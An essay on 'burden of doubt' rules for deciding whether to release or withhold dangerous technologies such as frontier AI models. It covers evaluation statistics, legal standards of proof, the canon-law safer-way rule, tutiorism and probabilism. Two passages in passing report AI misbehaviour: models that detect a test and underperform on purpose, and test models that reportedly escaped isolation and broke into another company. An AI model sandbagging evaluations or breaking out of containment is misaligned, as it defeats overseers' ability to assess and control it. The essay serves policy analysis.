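# The burden of doubt in releasing or withholding dangerous technologies

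## What a burden of doubt decides

A burden of doubt is a rule that determines whether doubt counts for releasing a technology or for withholding it when nobody can show whether the technology is safe or dangerous. Moral theologians, criminal courts, environmental lawyers and the agencies that license drugs and reactors have worked out such rules, and companies and governments now need one for the most capable AI systems. The phrase is not an established legal term. Lawyers speak of a burden of proof and a standard of proof, but each covers only part of the decision, so this report uses "burden of doubt" for the whole rule.

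Suppose a company plans to launch a new AI model on Monday. Its staff have spent six weeks trying to get the model to break into a well-defended computer network by itself, and it has completed several of the steps but never the whole job. The testers haven't shown that the model can do it, but they can't rule it out either, because a cleverer set-up or another month might have led it to succeed. The company must still decide on Monday whether to release the model. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI*.

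### Why testing can leave the doubt standing

The model in the example is a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. When a rule needs a more precise definition, people tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a large machine-learning conference, adopts the European Union's threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. It also covers smaller models when the claim at issue concerns dangerous capabilities or the case for a broad release.

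Developers examine such models with capability evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks or prompts, score what it does, and infer what it could do for a user. An evaluation meant to show that a dangerous capability is absent is called a rule-out test, and it is much harder to pass convincingly than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong the evidence from a clean result is. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model: a worse one, that it gives harmful answers at rate *p*, and a better one, that it gives them at a lower rate *q*. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds on the worse hypothesis are multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))^*n*.

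If a test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public test set, produces no failures, someone who began at even odds between failure rates of one in 100 and one in 200 should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7 percent, so the test is useful. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 44. If the higher rate is one in 100,000 and the lower is still half of it, the probability hardly changes. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

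These figures assume a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent prompts, and skilled testers can do far better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's made-up example, a method draws out the harm 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is acceptable. One failed attempt with that method gives as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. But a model that detects a test may deliberately underperform on it. More effort also can't remove an asymmetry in the evidence. A single harmful output that testers can reproduce is good evidence that the model is capable of it, while a thousand failures to produce one may only mean that they asked badly. So for rare and very grave harms, we should expect even competent testers to end up in the Monday situation.

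### The four elements

A rule for that Monday has to fix a default, say who must prove, say how strongly, and name a judge.

The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. Chemical Engineering and News' *The Burden of Proof* described an older practice in which technology was "considered innocent until proved guilty", so products went on the market unless someone convincingly showed harm. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the opposite default, a hold, for serious threats to health or the environment. He points out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that a hold need not be a ban and can be a restriction on use or a duty to warn.

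The burden of proof is one party's duty to produce evidence and persuade, or lose. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* gives the example of a case in which the plaintiff has the burden and nobody introduces any evidence, so the plaintiff loses. American courts long used the phrase for two separable duties at once, producing evidence and persuading the judge with it.

Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge who heard his claim found the evidence on each side equally good. Ondecko won because the US Department of Labor had a "true doubt" rule that decided ties in the claimant's favor. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, where O'Connor (1994), in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, held for a 6–3 majority that federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award,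 so a claimant with evenly balanced evidence loses. The two rules differed only in who had to persuade the judge. The medical evidence was the same under both, and so was the default, since even the department accepted that a claimant had to bring some evidence.

The standard of proof is how strongly the party with the burden must prove its case. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard sets how confident the fact-finder must be and divides the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary dispute over money, a preponderance of the evidence is enough, and the parties share the risk about equally. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all the risk on society. In Addington's case, the Court chose the intermediate standard of "clear and convincing"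 evidence.

Someone then has to decide whether the evidence meets the standard. For frontier models, this has mostly been the developer. When OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, it applied its own standard, which the model "didn't quite meet", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes eventually letting regulators decide, and letting them order more tests or safeguards when the results do not show acceptable safety.

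In the Monday example, suppose an outside evaluator concludes from the test results that there is an 80 percent chance the model cannot do the break-in. The current rule requires the company to keep the model in-house unless it persuades the evaluator, with 95 percent confidence, that the capability is absent. Because 80 percent falls short, the model stays in-house. Courts do not put numbers like these on their standards, but the numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each row below changes one element of the rule and keeps the evidence and the rest of the rule the same.

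| Element changed | New version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Selected customers may use the model until the company proves its case | Partial release |
| Who must persuade | Once the company has filed its tests, a regulator must show danger to 95 percent | Release |
| Standard | More likely than not | Release |
| Judge | The company's own safety team, which reads the same results as 97 percent | Release |

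Therefore, when people argue about whether a model is "safe enough", they are often arguing about one of these settings, though they may agree entirely about the tests.

### The two errors

Any such rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The error may be wrongful release, which means releasing a technology that turns out to be seriously harmful, or wrongful withholding, which means withholding one that would have been safe and useful. "Wrongful" describes the outcome and doesn't imply blame, since a careful judge with good evidence can make either error.

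The public sees wrongful releases and wrongful delays very differently. Most of the evidence comes from drug approval, and from critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in particular. Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, recalled a supervisor who accepted that the data on a drug were compelling but still refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller's example of a wrongful release is the swine flu vaccine of 1976, which caused temporary paralysis in a small number of patients and led the press, the public and Congress to attack everyone involved. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls wrongly delayed products "usually a media non-event". Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* reports at second hand that Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, could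 not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug.

All of these writers want a faster FDA, and anecdotes do not show how often officials think this way. But the underlying mechanism is hard to dispute. When a drug injures a patient, people can identify the victim and blame the product, but a patient who dies for lack of a drug seems to have died of the disease. Withholding a product also removes the evidence that would show whether this was a mistake, because nobody learns how it would have performed in use unless another country approves it first. Pandolfi can suggest a rough figure of 30,000 preventable American deaths from a three-year delay in approving beta blockers only because Britain had approved them earlier.

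The contrast is probably weaker for AI models. If a company withholds a model that would have found a flaw in hospital software, and criminals later exploit the flaw, the news will be about the criminals. But a wrongful release may also be hard to trace, because an attacker who had help from a model has no reason to mention it. A developer can also see the revenue it loses by withholding a model. Under the same written rule, an official who fears a scandal will lean toward withholding, while an executive who fears losing revenue will lean toward release. This is a large part of why it matters who judges. How grave each error is relative to the other is a separate question, and a formula can use the answer to set the standard of proof.

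### Doubts that more testing would not settle

So far the doubt has been about facts, such as whether this model can break into the network and whether releasing it will harm somebody. Doubt can also be about a rule. Suppose the testers settled the facts, and everyone agreed that releasing the model carried a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a major attack that would not otherwise happen. The company could still wonder whether it may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it, and further tests would not help. It also has no accepted industry rule to consult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to get developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

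In practice, doubts about facts and doubts about what is permitted are mixed together, often in a single word. In Addington v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that whether an accused person committed an act is a plain question of fact, but whether a patient is ill and dangerous depends on what the facts mean, which experts have to interpret. Similarly, someone who calls an AI model "dangerous" is usually making one claim about what it can do and another about how much of that is tolerable. The distinction matters for the older moral rules because some of them were made for doubts about what is permitted and fit doubts about facts badly.

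Doubts of fact also differ in whether anyone can quantify them. A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, and an insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from its records. Economists often call such cases "risk" and use "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can state the odds. Catastrophic misuse of AI falls mostly under uncertainty. Kaur notes that the underlying rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are disputed and largely unmeasured. The calculation about clean test results does not supply them. It uses two assumed rates to show how far a result should move an opinion, but not where the opinion should start. If two judges start far apart, a weak test will leave them far apart, and the decision will then depend mostly on the default and the burden of proof.

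### Degrees of release

A developer facing the Monday decision can withhold the technology or release it to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four degrees of access matter most for handling doubt.

The lowest level is internal use, where the developer's own staff and systems still run the model but nobody else does. Under the terminology in the post *Staged release*, this would count as deployment but not release, because release requires outside users. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".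 In the summer of 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News.

The next option is restricted access, in which the developer admits only chosen users or blocks some functions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Toby Shevlane's "structured access", in which users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that a developer who starts with a few selected customers can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and gains time to find faults while few people can exploit them. General access through the company's servers opens the same interface to everyone. The developer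 can still withdraw access, but it cannot undo what users have already done, and with millions of users it will notice less of the abuse.

The last degree of release is publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes models with downloadable weights from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the source code and training data. The difference hardly matters to a developer that later regrets the release, because it can't recall the copies on other people's computers in either case.

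The same doubt can therefore justify different decisions for different degrees of release. The company might reasonably let fifty vetted security firms use the Monday model but refuse to publish its weights. Even publication can happen in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion in November. At each stage it could look for misuse and decide whether to continue, but it could not take back the versions it had already released.

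## The safer-way rule in canon law and moral theology

The safer-way rule is the maxim that a person in doubt must take the course that avoids the risk of grave wrong. Medieval popes applied it to priests who might have killed someone, canon lawyers adapted it for judges, and by the eighteenth century moral theologians were teaching it with stock cases about hunters and physicians. It sets a very simple burden of doubt, because any doubt counts against the riskier course, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which course is riskier.

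### The priest and the knife

In 1189, a bishop and an abbot wrote to Pope Clement III about a priest who had tried to beat a member of his household with his belt. A knife had slipped from a sheath on the belt and cut the man slightly in the back. He recovered, but some time later died of what people said was a different and graver illness. Nobody knew for certain whether the wound had contributed to his death.

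Clement answered that "in doubts we ought to choose the safer path". In the Latin text printed in Duggan's *Decretal letters to Hungary* (1992), he told them to bar the priest from serving in the higher orders of the clergy, and so from saying Mass. After a suitable penance, they could let him serve in the minor orders, which had humbler duties such as reading in church. If they lawfully established that the man had died of another illness, the priest could return to his old work.

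The letter sets a complete rule for the burden of doubt. The priest must stay away from the altar unless another cause of death is proved, and the bishop and the abbot judge the proof. The story as Clement heard it leaned in the priest's favor, since the wound had healed and there was another illness to blame. A court that went by the balance of probabilities might well have restored him. Clement didn't compare the two explanations, because unresolved doubt was enough for him to keep the priest from the altar.

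The safer path avoided the risk that a man who had killed would serve at the altar. It could not help the victim, who was already dead, and nothing in the letter protects future victims, since the priest could go on living among people and wearing a belt. Gregorius IX later included Clement's letter in *Decretalium compilatio*, the official collection of papal rulings he issued for the whole Church. The ruling just before it bars from the priesthood a deacon of good learning and character who "seems" to have given cause for a killing.

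The worry about shedding blood was much older than either ruling. The fourth-century bishop Basil the Great wanted even lawful soldiers who had killed to abstain from communion for three years, according to Gallanis's *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*, a review of a book by the legal historian James Whitman.

### From the altar to the bench

Pope Innocent III, who took office nine years after Clement's letter, also urged the clergy to take the safer path and avoid the stain of blood. In 1215 a Church council under him forbade priests to bless trials by ordeal. In an ordeal, the accused carried a red-hot iron or went into a pit of water, and the court read God's verdict from the wound or from whether the person sank. Courts couldn't hold ordeals without a priest, so people had to decide who was guilty. In much of continental Europe a judge made this decision, and the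 usual punishments for serious crimes were death and mutilation.

A judge who condemned an innocent person might therefore be a murderer in the eyes of God. According to Decock in *The Judge’s Conscience and the Protection of the Criminal Defendant*, the paintings of divine judgment in old European courtrooms were there partly to remind judges of this. As Gallanis summarizes Whitman's argument, canon lawyers developed the rule *in dubio pro reo*, "in doubt you must decide for ...", from what Clement and Innocent had told the clergy. The rule protected the accused, but it grew out of the judge's fear for himself. Whitman traces the English jury's rule of reasonable doubt to a similar origin.

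In History News Network's *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?*, Whitman quotes the standard theological formula that in cases of doubt, "the safer way is not to act at all". He also quotes a longer version from Church law, which applies wherever a person's salvation is in peril and adds that "a judge who is in doubt must refuse to judge".

Clement told people to choose the safer of two paths but did not specify which one was safer. These later wordings add the claim that doing nothing is always safer. That is often true, but it can be false in a particular case.

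The person who bears the burden of caution also changes. Clement's maxim guided two officials in deciding about the priest, who lost his ministry because of their doubt. In the later formula, people in doubt restrict their own conduct.

### The argument and three cases

The reasoning behind the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To act while doubting that the act is lawful is to accept the risk of doing grave wrong.
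2. One may not accept that risk when abstaining is open and innocent.
3. So, when abstaining is open and innocent, one must abstain.

Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher of the late twentieth century, restated the argument in *Living a Christian Life*. He tells people in doubt about an act to ask whether they would have a clear duty to do it if it turned out to be permissible. If they are confident that some alternative is acceptable, they have no such duty, and acting anyway would run an unnecessary and therefore unreasonable risk of doing wrong. Grisez adds that a doubt needs a positive reason behind it, and that when the matter is important, the person should first try to settle the doubt with the help of a good adviser.

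Grisez's best example is the hunter who sees something move in the bushes and can't tell whether it is an animal or a child. The hunter must assume it is a child. Grisez takes this norm from Alphonsus Liguori, the most influential Catholic moral theologian of the eighteenth century, and bases his examples on Liguori's.

The first premise is convincing here. A hunter who fires and hits a child cannot excuse himself by saying that he hoped for a deer, because he was prepared to shoot whatever was there. On Grisez's account of intention, people who wholeheartedly want to avoid killing anyone will choose means that reliably avoid it, so a hunter who fires into the bush wants to avoid killing only half-heartedly. The second premise is even easier to accept, because the hunter loses only a deer by lowering his gun.

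But the same case exposes a gap in the first premise. Even a hunter with a clear view of a deer runs a tiny risk that a person is lying in the grass behind it. If every possibility of harm counted as a doubt, nobody could hunt or drive a cart through a village. Grisez accepts that every human act carries some risk of harmful side effects. His requirement of a positive reason deals with the extreme cases, since a moving shape is a reason to hold fire but the mere thought that someone might be there is not.

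Between these extremes the requirement doesn't help much. Suppose the hunter has heard that a walker crosses this forest about once a year. That is a positive reason of a sort, but most people would still let him shoot at a deer he can see. The rule needs a threshold for what counts as a doubt, even though it appears to do without probabilities. The argument doesn't supply that threshold.

The physician's case is harder to fit into the formula. Grisez says that a physician who is unsure whether a new treatment will work should use a standard treatment that he knows will work. This advice is sensible, but a physician who follows it abstains only from the new treatment. If he took the formula literally and did nothing, the patient might die of the disease. Clement's wording suits this case much better than the later one, because the safer path is another treatment.

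Grisez gives two conditions for taking the safe side in a doubt about facts. The person must be unsure whether an action will fulfill a clear responsibility, and must have an acceptable alternative that would fulfill it more surely. A physician with no standard treatment to offer meets the first condition but not the second, so the rule does not apply. If patients with the disease nearly always die untreated, it would be odd to call even a fairly dangerous remedy riskier than withholding it.

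A judge who doubts whether the accused is guilty resembles the hunter, because he may kill an innocent person if he condemns the accused. Acquittal avoids that risk, but an acquitted murderer may kill again, so the safer choice for the accused may be more dangerous for other people.

A defender of the rule can reply that the murderer alone is to blame for his later crimes, while the judge would have been to blame for a wrongful execution. This is a strong reply, but it takes "innocent" in the second premise to mean that the judge does no wrong by abstaining, even if harm follows. People who think we are almost as responsible for the harm we fail to prevent as for the harm we do will reject the premise in the judge's case, though they can still accept it in the hunter's.

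### Safer for whom

When the hunter lowers his gun, he protects both the person who may be in the bush and his own soul. The same choice does not always protect both. The clearest example is a case that theologians and lawyers argued about for centuries, in which a judge knows for certain, from something he learned outside the courtroom, that the accused is innocent, but lying witnesses have proved a capital crime under the rules of evidence.

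The judge in this case has no doubt that the defendant is innocent. The case is useful because it forces a choice between the judge's safety from sin and the defendant's life. Decock recounts that Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, set out three steps for the judge. He must first question the witnesses more closely and look for a way to free the man. If that fails, he should send the case to a superior. If he can't do that either, he may sentence the man to death without sin, because the false witnesses are his killers.

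Domingo de Soto, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, defended the same conclusion on grounds of public order. He reasoned that a judge may not condemn a man on private knowledge alone, so it would be inconsistent to let him acquit on it. If he could, any judge could escape his duty by claiming secret knowledge, and the public would lose faith in the courts. These are serious arguments about how to run a court, but they don't help the man on trial. Soto seems to have felt this himself, since he suggested that a judge who was certain of the man's innocence might help him escape from prison, if it caused no public scandal.

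The English reformer John Wycliffe thought that a judge should resign rather than convict an innocent man. Resigning spares the judge guilt, but it may not save the accused, because the next judge will hear the same witnesses. Joseph Hall, a seventeenth-century English writer, demanded more and accused Soto of cowardice for not urging the judge to accept death himself rather than sentence an innocent man to it.

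Leonard Lessius, an Antwerp-born theologian writing at the start of the seventeenth century, accepted Aquinas's answer for civil cases and minor crimes but rejected it where the penalty was death. He argued that no public good can justify directly killing an innocent person. He replied to the argument from public order that judges must follow the evidence because that is usually the best way to reach truth and justice, so the reason for the rule disappears when they know that the evidence leads to a false verdict. He imagined false witnesses whose testimony convicts a whole monastery of treason, and thought that nobody would dare to say that a judge who knew the truth must have all the monks burned.

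Yet even Lessius conceded that a judge could follow Aquinas with a safe conscience, though he thought the opposite view was nearer to the truth. So a course could be "safe" for the judge even when Lessius believed it was wrong.

"Safer" can therefore mean that the person deciding is less likely to be guilty of a grave wrong, or that somebody else is less likely to suffer a grave harm. Passing responsibility on to witnesses or a jury helps the person deciding to avoid guilt. Decock repeats Whitman's comparison with the firing squad, where each soldier can hope that he did not fire the fatal shot. This makes the soldiers feel less guilty but does not protect the prisoner.

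Grisez's version comes much closer to protecting the person at risk. In an earlier book, *Christian Moral Principles*, he argues that a drunk driver should normally assume that someone will be hurt, because it is grossly unfair to take such risks with other people's well-being. On this view, the driver should be cautious because of what he owes to the people on the road. This version is more useful for decisions about dangerous technologies, since the public gains nothing when a developer or an official merely avoids blame.

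### When abstaining is not harmless

Every version of the argument requires that the person be able to abstain without doing grave wrong. The hunter can, but a physician without a standard treatment may not be able to, and whether the judge can depends on how far he is responsible for what an acquitted man does next. A developer that holds back an AI model can't take this for granted either, if the model would have prevented some serious harm.

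Where the condition fails, Grisez gives different advice for different kinds of doubt. Some people doubt whether an act is permissible but are sure they must do it if it is. *Living a Christian Life* gives two examples: Germans under the Nazis who did not know whether killing a tyrant could be right, but were convinced that, if it could be, they had to join the plot against Hitler; and poor parents who are unsure whether they may take someone else's food for their hungry children. Grisez tells both groups to follow whichever view they judge more likely to be true.

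This is a very large change in the standard of proof. When acting is optional, a single reasonable doubt about whether the act is permissible forbids it. When acting would be a duty if permissible, the same doubt forbids nothing unless the case against the act is the more probable one. An engaged couple who are 80 percent sure that some intimate behavior is permissible must still avoid it, since they have other ways to show affection. Plotters who are 60 percent sure that they may kill the tyrant should go ahead. (The percentages are only illustrations, and Grisez does not use any.)

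The advice works poorly for acts that nobody has a duty to perform but that would do a great deal of good. Read strictly, it requires people who doubt whether such an act is permissible to give it up whenever they have an acceptable alternative, without considering how much good would be lost if withholding it were a mistake.

When the doubt is about facts, Grisez compares the responsibilities on each side. Firefighters rightly use methods that are more dangerous to themselves because they have a more compelling duty to the people in the burning building. *Christian Moral Principles* likewise allows someone to drive in a condition that would normally keep them off the road if there is no other way to save a life. Grisez's test is whether reasonable people would want others to take that risk for them or for those they love.

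Grisez also discusses the decision whether to build a nuclear power plant. He says citizens and officials should estimate the risk of a grave accident as accurately as they can, rather than ignoring it or rejecting the plant as though an accident were certain. They should then treat the risk itself as a side effect of building the plant and ask whether they have a good enough reason to accept it. A greater risk requires a more important reason.

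This advice is reasonable, but it is no longer the safer-way rule, because the officials now weigh the probability and gravity of the harm against the good the plant would do. Grisez doesn't say how to weigh them, beyond telling the officials to apply the same moral considerations that would rule out the harm if it were certain, so two careful officials could follow his instructions and reach opposite decisions.

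The last situation is perplexity, in which every option seems wrong. Grisez first asks perplexed people to look for a mistake. They may have created the problem through an earlier wrong choice, like a smuggler who must either bribe the customs officers or kill them. He ought to give up smuggling. Or they may have treated a flexible norm as absolute, like a girl who thinks she must never tell on another child, even one who is playing with matches and gasoline. If they find no mistake and still have to choose, they should choose what seems the lesser moral evil.

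Grisez is confident that a right option always exists, even if it is "simply to abstain from action and accept the bad consequences". He bases this on God's goodness and providence, and acknowledges that some philosophers think every choice is wrong in some situations. Without his theological premise, the condition behind the safer-way rule may not hold in the most important cases.

### Tutiorism

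Tutiorism, from the Latin *tutior*, "safer", is the view that the safer-way rule applies whenever there is doubt about what is permitted. Tutiorists hold that if there is any real possibility that a duty exists, it binds the conscience just as a known duty would, even when there are strong reasons to think otherwise.

Most theologians in the medieval and early modern schools required people to follow the safer opinion only where the possible harm was especially serious, as in matters of faith or of grave bodily injury outside war. In other cases it was optional.

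Tutiorists and probabilists would both tell the hunter not to shoot. Probabilism let people follow a well-supported opinion that an act was permitted even if the opposite opinion had better support, but, as Grisez points out, it applied to doubtful laws and not to uncertain facts. The two camps differed over cases like that of a merchant who knows the terms of a loan but finds that experts disagree about whether it counts as usury. Under tutiorism he must not make the loan.

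The case for tutiorism is the same two-premise argument. The merchant who makes the loan risks sinning, and he could avoid that risk by keeping his money. If the argument works for the hunter, a tutiorist can ask why it shouldn't work for the merchant.

One answer is that a small sacrifice in each case adds up to a very restricted life. Grisez similarly argues in *Christian Moral Principles* that human laws, which exist to guide people's life together, would immobilize people if everyone had to resolve every doubt of fact before acting. He therefore lets people act on what reasonable and law-abiding people would judge probable.

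Tutiorism also has a problem when there is a possible duty on each side. The hungry parents may have a duty to take the food or a duty not to. If every possible duty binds like a known one, they must both take it and leave it. A tutiorist could tell them to avoid the graver possible wrong, but would then have to compare theft with letting children starve, and probably also ask how likely each is to be wrong.

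The merchant's case also raises the question of who can create a doubt. If forty respected authors think the loan is lawful and one gives a serious argument that it is usury, then under strict tutiorism that one argument is enough to forbid the loan to every merchant.

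## Probabilism and the other rivals of the safer-way rule

Applied to every doubt, the safer-way rule makes every disputed prohibition binding, so the strictest respectable theologian in effect makes the law for everyone else. A merchant may not lend if even one author in forty calls the loan usury. Since some expert can be found to object to a great many things, much else would be forbidden too. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez thinks that applying the rule this way would have paralyzed ordinary Catholics whenever moral questions were unsettled, or slowly smothered them with the restrictions theologians proposed. From the late sixteenth century, many theologians preferred probabilism.

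### A doubtful law does not bind

Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar who taught at Salamanca in Spain, set out the rule in 1577. According to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), he taught that a person may follow a probable opinion "even though the opposing opinion is more probable". The idea spread quickly. A seventeenth-century Jesuit claimed, with only slight exaggeration, that Catholic theologians of every school had been probabilists until 1638.

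Probabilists agreed with their opponents that nobody may act while still doubting that the act is lawful. They differed over how to remove the doubt. The merchant must first study the arguments and consult the authorities. If he still can't tell whether the loan is usury, he turns to the principle that "a doubtful law does not bind". He remains unsure whether a law forbids such loans, but he is now sure that a law this doubtful does not bind him, so he can lend with a clear conscience. Probabilists used this principle against the first premise of the safer-way argument, that whoever acts in doubt accepts the risk of doing grave wrong.

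The main argument for the principle is that a law binds only after the lawgiver has made it known. If there are solid reasons to think that no such law exists, the lawgiver has not made it known well enough for it to bind. This is convincing for a town council, which can't fairly fine people for ignoring an order it never posted. Probabilists extended the argument to divine and natural law, arguing that God is no more exacting than a human legislator.

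Their critics replied that solid reasons against a law show only that it has *probably* not been made known well enough, and whether such a law binds is the question at issue. Grisez objects more fundamentally that morality is not a legal system. He thinks probabilism is the more reasonable policy for someone who wants to obey a just legal system and can't find out what it requires, but that people who want to do what is right should ask which opinion is more likely to be true. His objection is especially strong where the wrong consists in hurting someone, because harm doesn't depend on public notice in the way that a law's binding force may.

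### How much support an opinion needs

Theologians called the strict opinion "safe" and the permissive opinion "less safe", because a person who follows the strict opinion can't break the disputed law. The rival systems differ in how much support the permissive opinion needs before anyone may act on it.

| System | Support that the permissive opinion needs |
|---|---|
| Tutiorism | The highest probability or, in the strictest version, certainty |
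| Probabiliorism | More support than the strict opinion |
| Equiprobabilism | As much support as the strict opinion, or nearly as much |
| Probabilism | Solid support, even if the strict opinion has more |
| Laxism | Slight support |

Suppose several good theologians defend the loan, but the merchant himself thinks there is only about a one-in-three chance that they are right. A probabilist or a laxist would let him lend, and the others would not. If he thought the two opinions equally strong, an equiprobabilist would let him lend as well. (The theologians did not use numbers like these, and "solid support" does not correspond to any particular percentage.)

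Equiprobabilism, which Liguori adopted in about 1762, adds a rule about defaults. When opinions are evenly balanced, the merchant may lend if the doubt is whether a law against the loan ever existed. If the law certainly existed and the doubt is whether it has lapsed, he must obey it until the case for its lapse is stronger. Equiprobabilists compared this to property, where the person who already possesses something keeps it when ownership is in doubt. Probabilists answered that liberty is always in possession, because a law presupposes people who were free before it.

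Probabiliorists argued that in a practical doubt we should choose the opinion more likely to keep us from sin. Probabilists replied that the strict opinion always does this best, so the argument leads to tutiorism. This reply works against anyone who cares only about avoiding sin. A probabiliorist who also thinks it bad to forbid innocent acts can answer it, but then has to explain why wrongly permitting an act and wrongly forbidding one should count equally, as they do under a rule that follows the more probable opinion.

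A later system, compensationism, required a doubtful act to bring a greater benefit when the law against it was more important or the opinion permitting it was weaker. This seems to me an improvement because it lets the stakes affect the answer, but few theologians accepted it. Probabilists objected that it would forbid every doubtful act that brought no special benefit, and that preserving one's liberty was benefit enough.

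### What made an opinion probable

An opinion was "probable" if its arguments or its supporters could lead many prudent people to accept it. It did not have to be more likely than not, so two opposite opinions could both be probable. Tauer (1984) notes in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo* that the word could cover fairly small probabilities.

Support for an opinion could come from reasons or from authority. On the usual probabilist view, five or six theologians known for learning and prudence were enough if they had reached the opinion independently and answered any telling objections, and if no authoritative decision had set it aside. Authors who merely collected other people's opinions did not count, however many there were. One theologian could be enough if his authority was exceptional, as Liguori's was.

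*Probabilism reconsidered* (2014) argues that probabilism originally addressed how much weight experts should give their peers' opinions when advising laypeople. An expert could defer to a colleague's opinion while still thinking his own more probable. A confessor who considered the loan usurious could therefore let the merchant follow other respected theologians. Bernard Häring, a twentieth-century theologian whom Tauer quotes, went further and said that a confessor may never refuse absolution to someone who follows prudent and learned moralists, even if the confessor thinks those moralists are wrong.

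This protected people who happened to have a strict confessor. But critics argued that medical cases showed probabilism was wrong. A physician who prescribes a remedy because a respected colleague favors it, when he himself thinks another is more likely to work, risks his patient's life even if the colleague's reputation excuses him.

### Pascal's attack and the papal condemnations

Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, complaining that a person who wants permission can always find an authority willing to give it. The probabilists replied that the support of five or six authorities makes an opinion probable only if those authorities are learned, prudent and independent, and the opinion has withstood the arguments against it.

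Independence alone is not enough to answer Pascal. Suppose a hundred theologians consider a practice that is in fact wrong, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that at least one approves is over 99 percent, and the chance that at least five do is about 56 percent. A penitent who can consult all hundred and cite only the approvals will usually get his permission, although nearly all of them disagree with it. The probabilists' reply therefore has to rest on the requirement that the opinion survive the arguments against it. This is a good requirement, but someone has to judge whether an opinion meets it, and the person who wants the permission is poorly placed to do so.

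Pope Alexander VII condemned Pascal's letters in 1657, but eight years later he also condemned an opinion of the kind Pascal had mocked. As translated in *Sources of Catholic Dogma 1100-1200*, it held that an opinion in a book by a modern author should count as probable unless the Holy See was known to have rejected it. Under that rule, people could have acted on the opinions in any new book until they learned that Rome had rejected them.

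In March 1679 Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions. A London publisher printed them the same year, in Latin and English, as *A Decree Made at Rome, The Second of March, 1679*. According to the third, we always act prudently when we rely on the probability of an opinion, "were it ever so small", as long as we stay within the bounds of probability. This is the central claim of laxism. Probabilists could accept its condemnation because they required an opinion to have solid support. The decree calls the propositions "at least scandalous and pernicious in practice", and the hostile preface to the London edition complained that this wording condemns their effects without calling them evil in themselves.

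Innocent himself sympathized with probabiliorism. In 1680 he ordered the head of the Jesuits to let members write for it and against probabilism, but he did not forbid them to defend probabilism.

In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned a proposition at the opposite extreme. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, had taught that one may not follow a probable permissive opinion, "even if it is the most probable among probable opinions". This is the most extreme form of tutiorism, since it demands certainty. Alexander did not endorse following a less probable opinion, and other theologians went on to develop a moderate tutiorism. Together, the two decrees ruled out acting on the slightest support and refusing to act on even the strongest, but they did not settle the argument among probabilists, equiprobabilists and probabiliorists.

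### Where probabilists required the safer course

Probabilists applied their rule only when the sole question was whether an act was lawful. They usually required the safer course when something else was at stake, such as the validity of a sacrament, a goal the person had a duty to achieve, or someone else's established rights.

A priest performing a baptism may not use a liquid that is only probably water when he could use one that is certainly water. If he is wrong, the child remains unbaptized, however good his reasons were. The first proposition condemned in 1679 would have let clergy rely on a merely probable opinion about a sacrament's validity, except in baptism and the ordination of priests and bishops. The second was that a judge is probably permitted to decide a case by the less probable opinion. In both situations, someone other than the person relying on the opinion suffers if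 it is wrong.

On the prevailing view, someone who knows he owed money but is not sure he repaid it must pay at least in proportion to the doubt. If he owed 100 coins and thinks there is an even chance he has repaid them, he must pay at least 50. This is one of the few places in the tradition where doubt leads to a partial remedy instead of deciding the whole matter one way.

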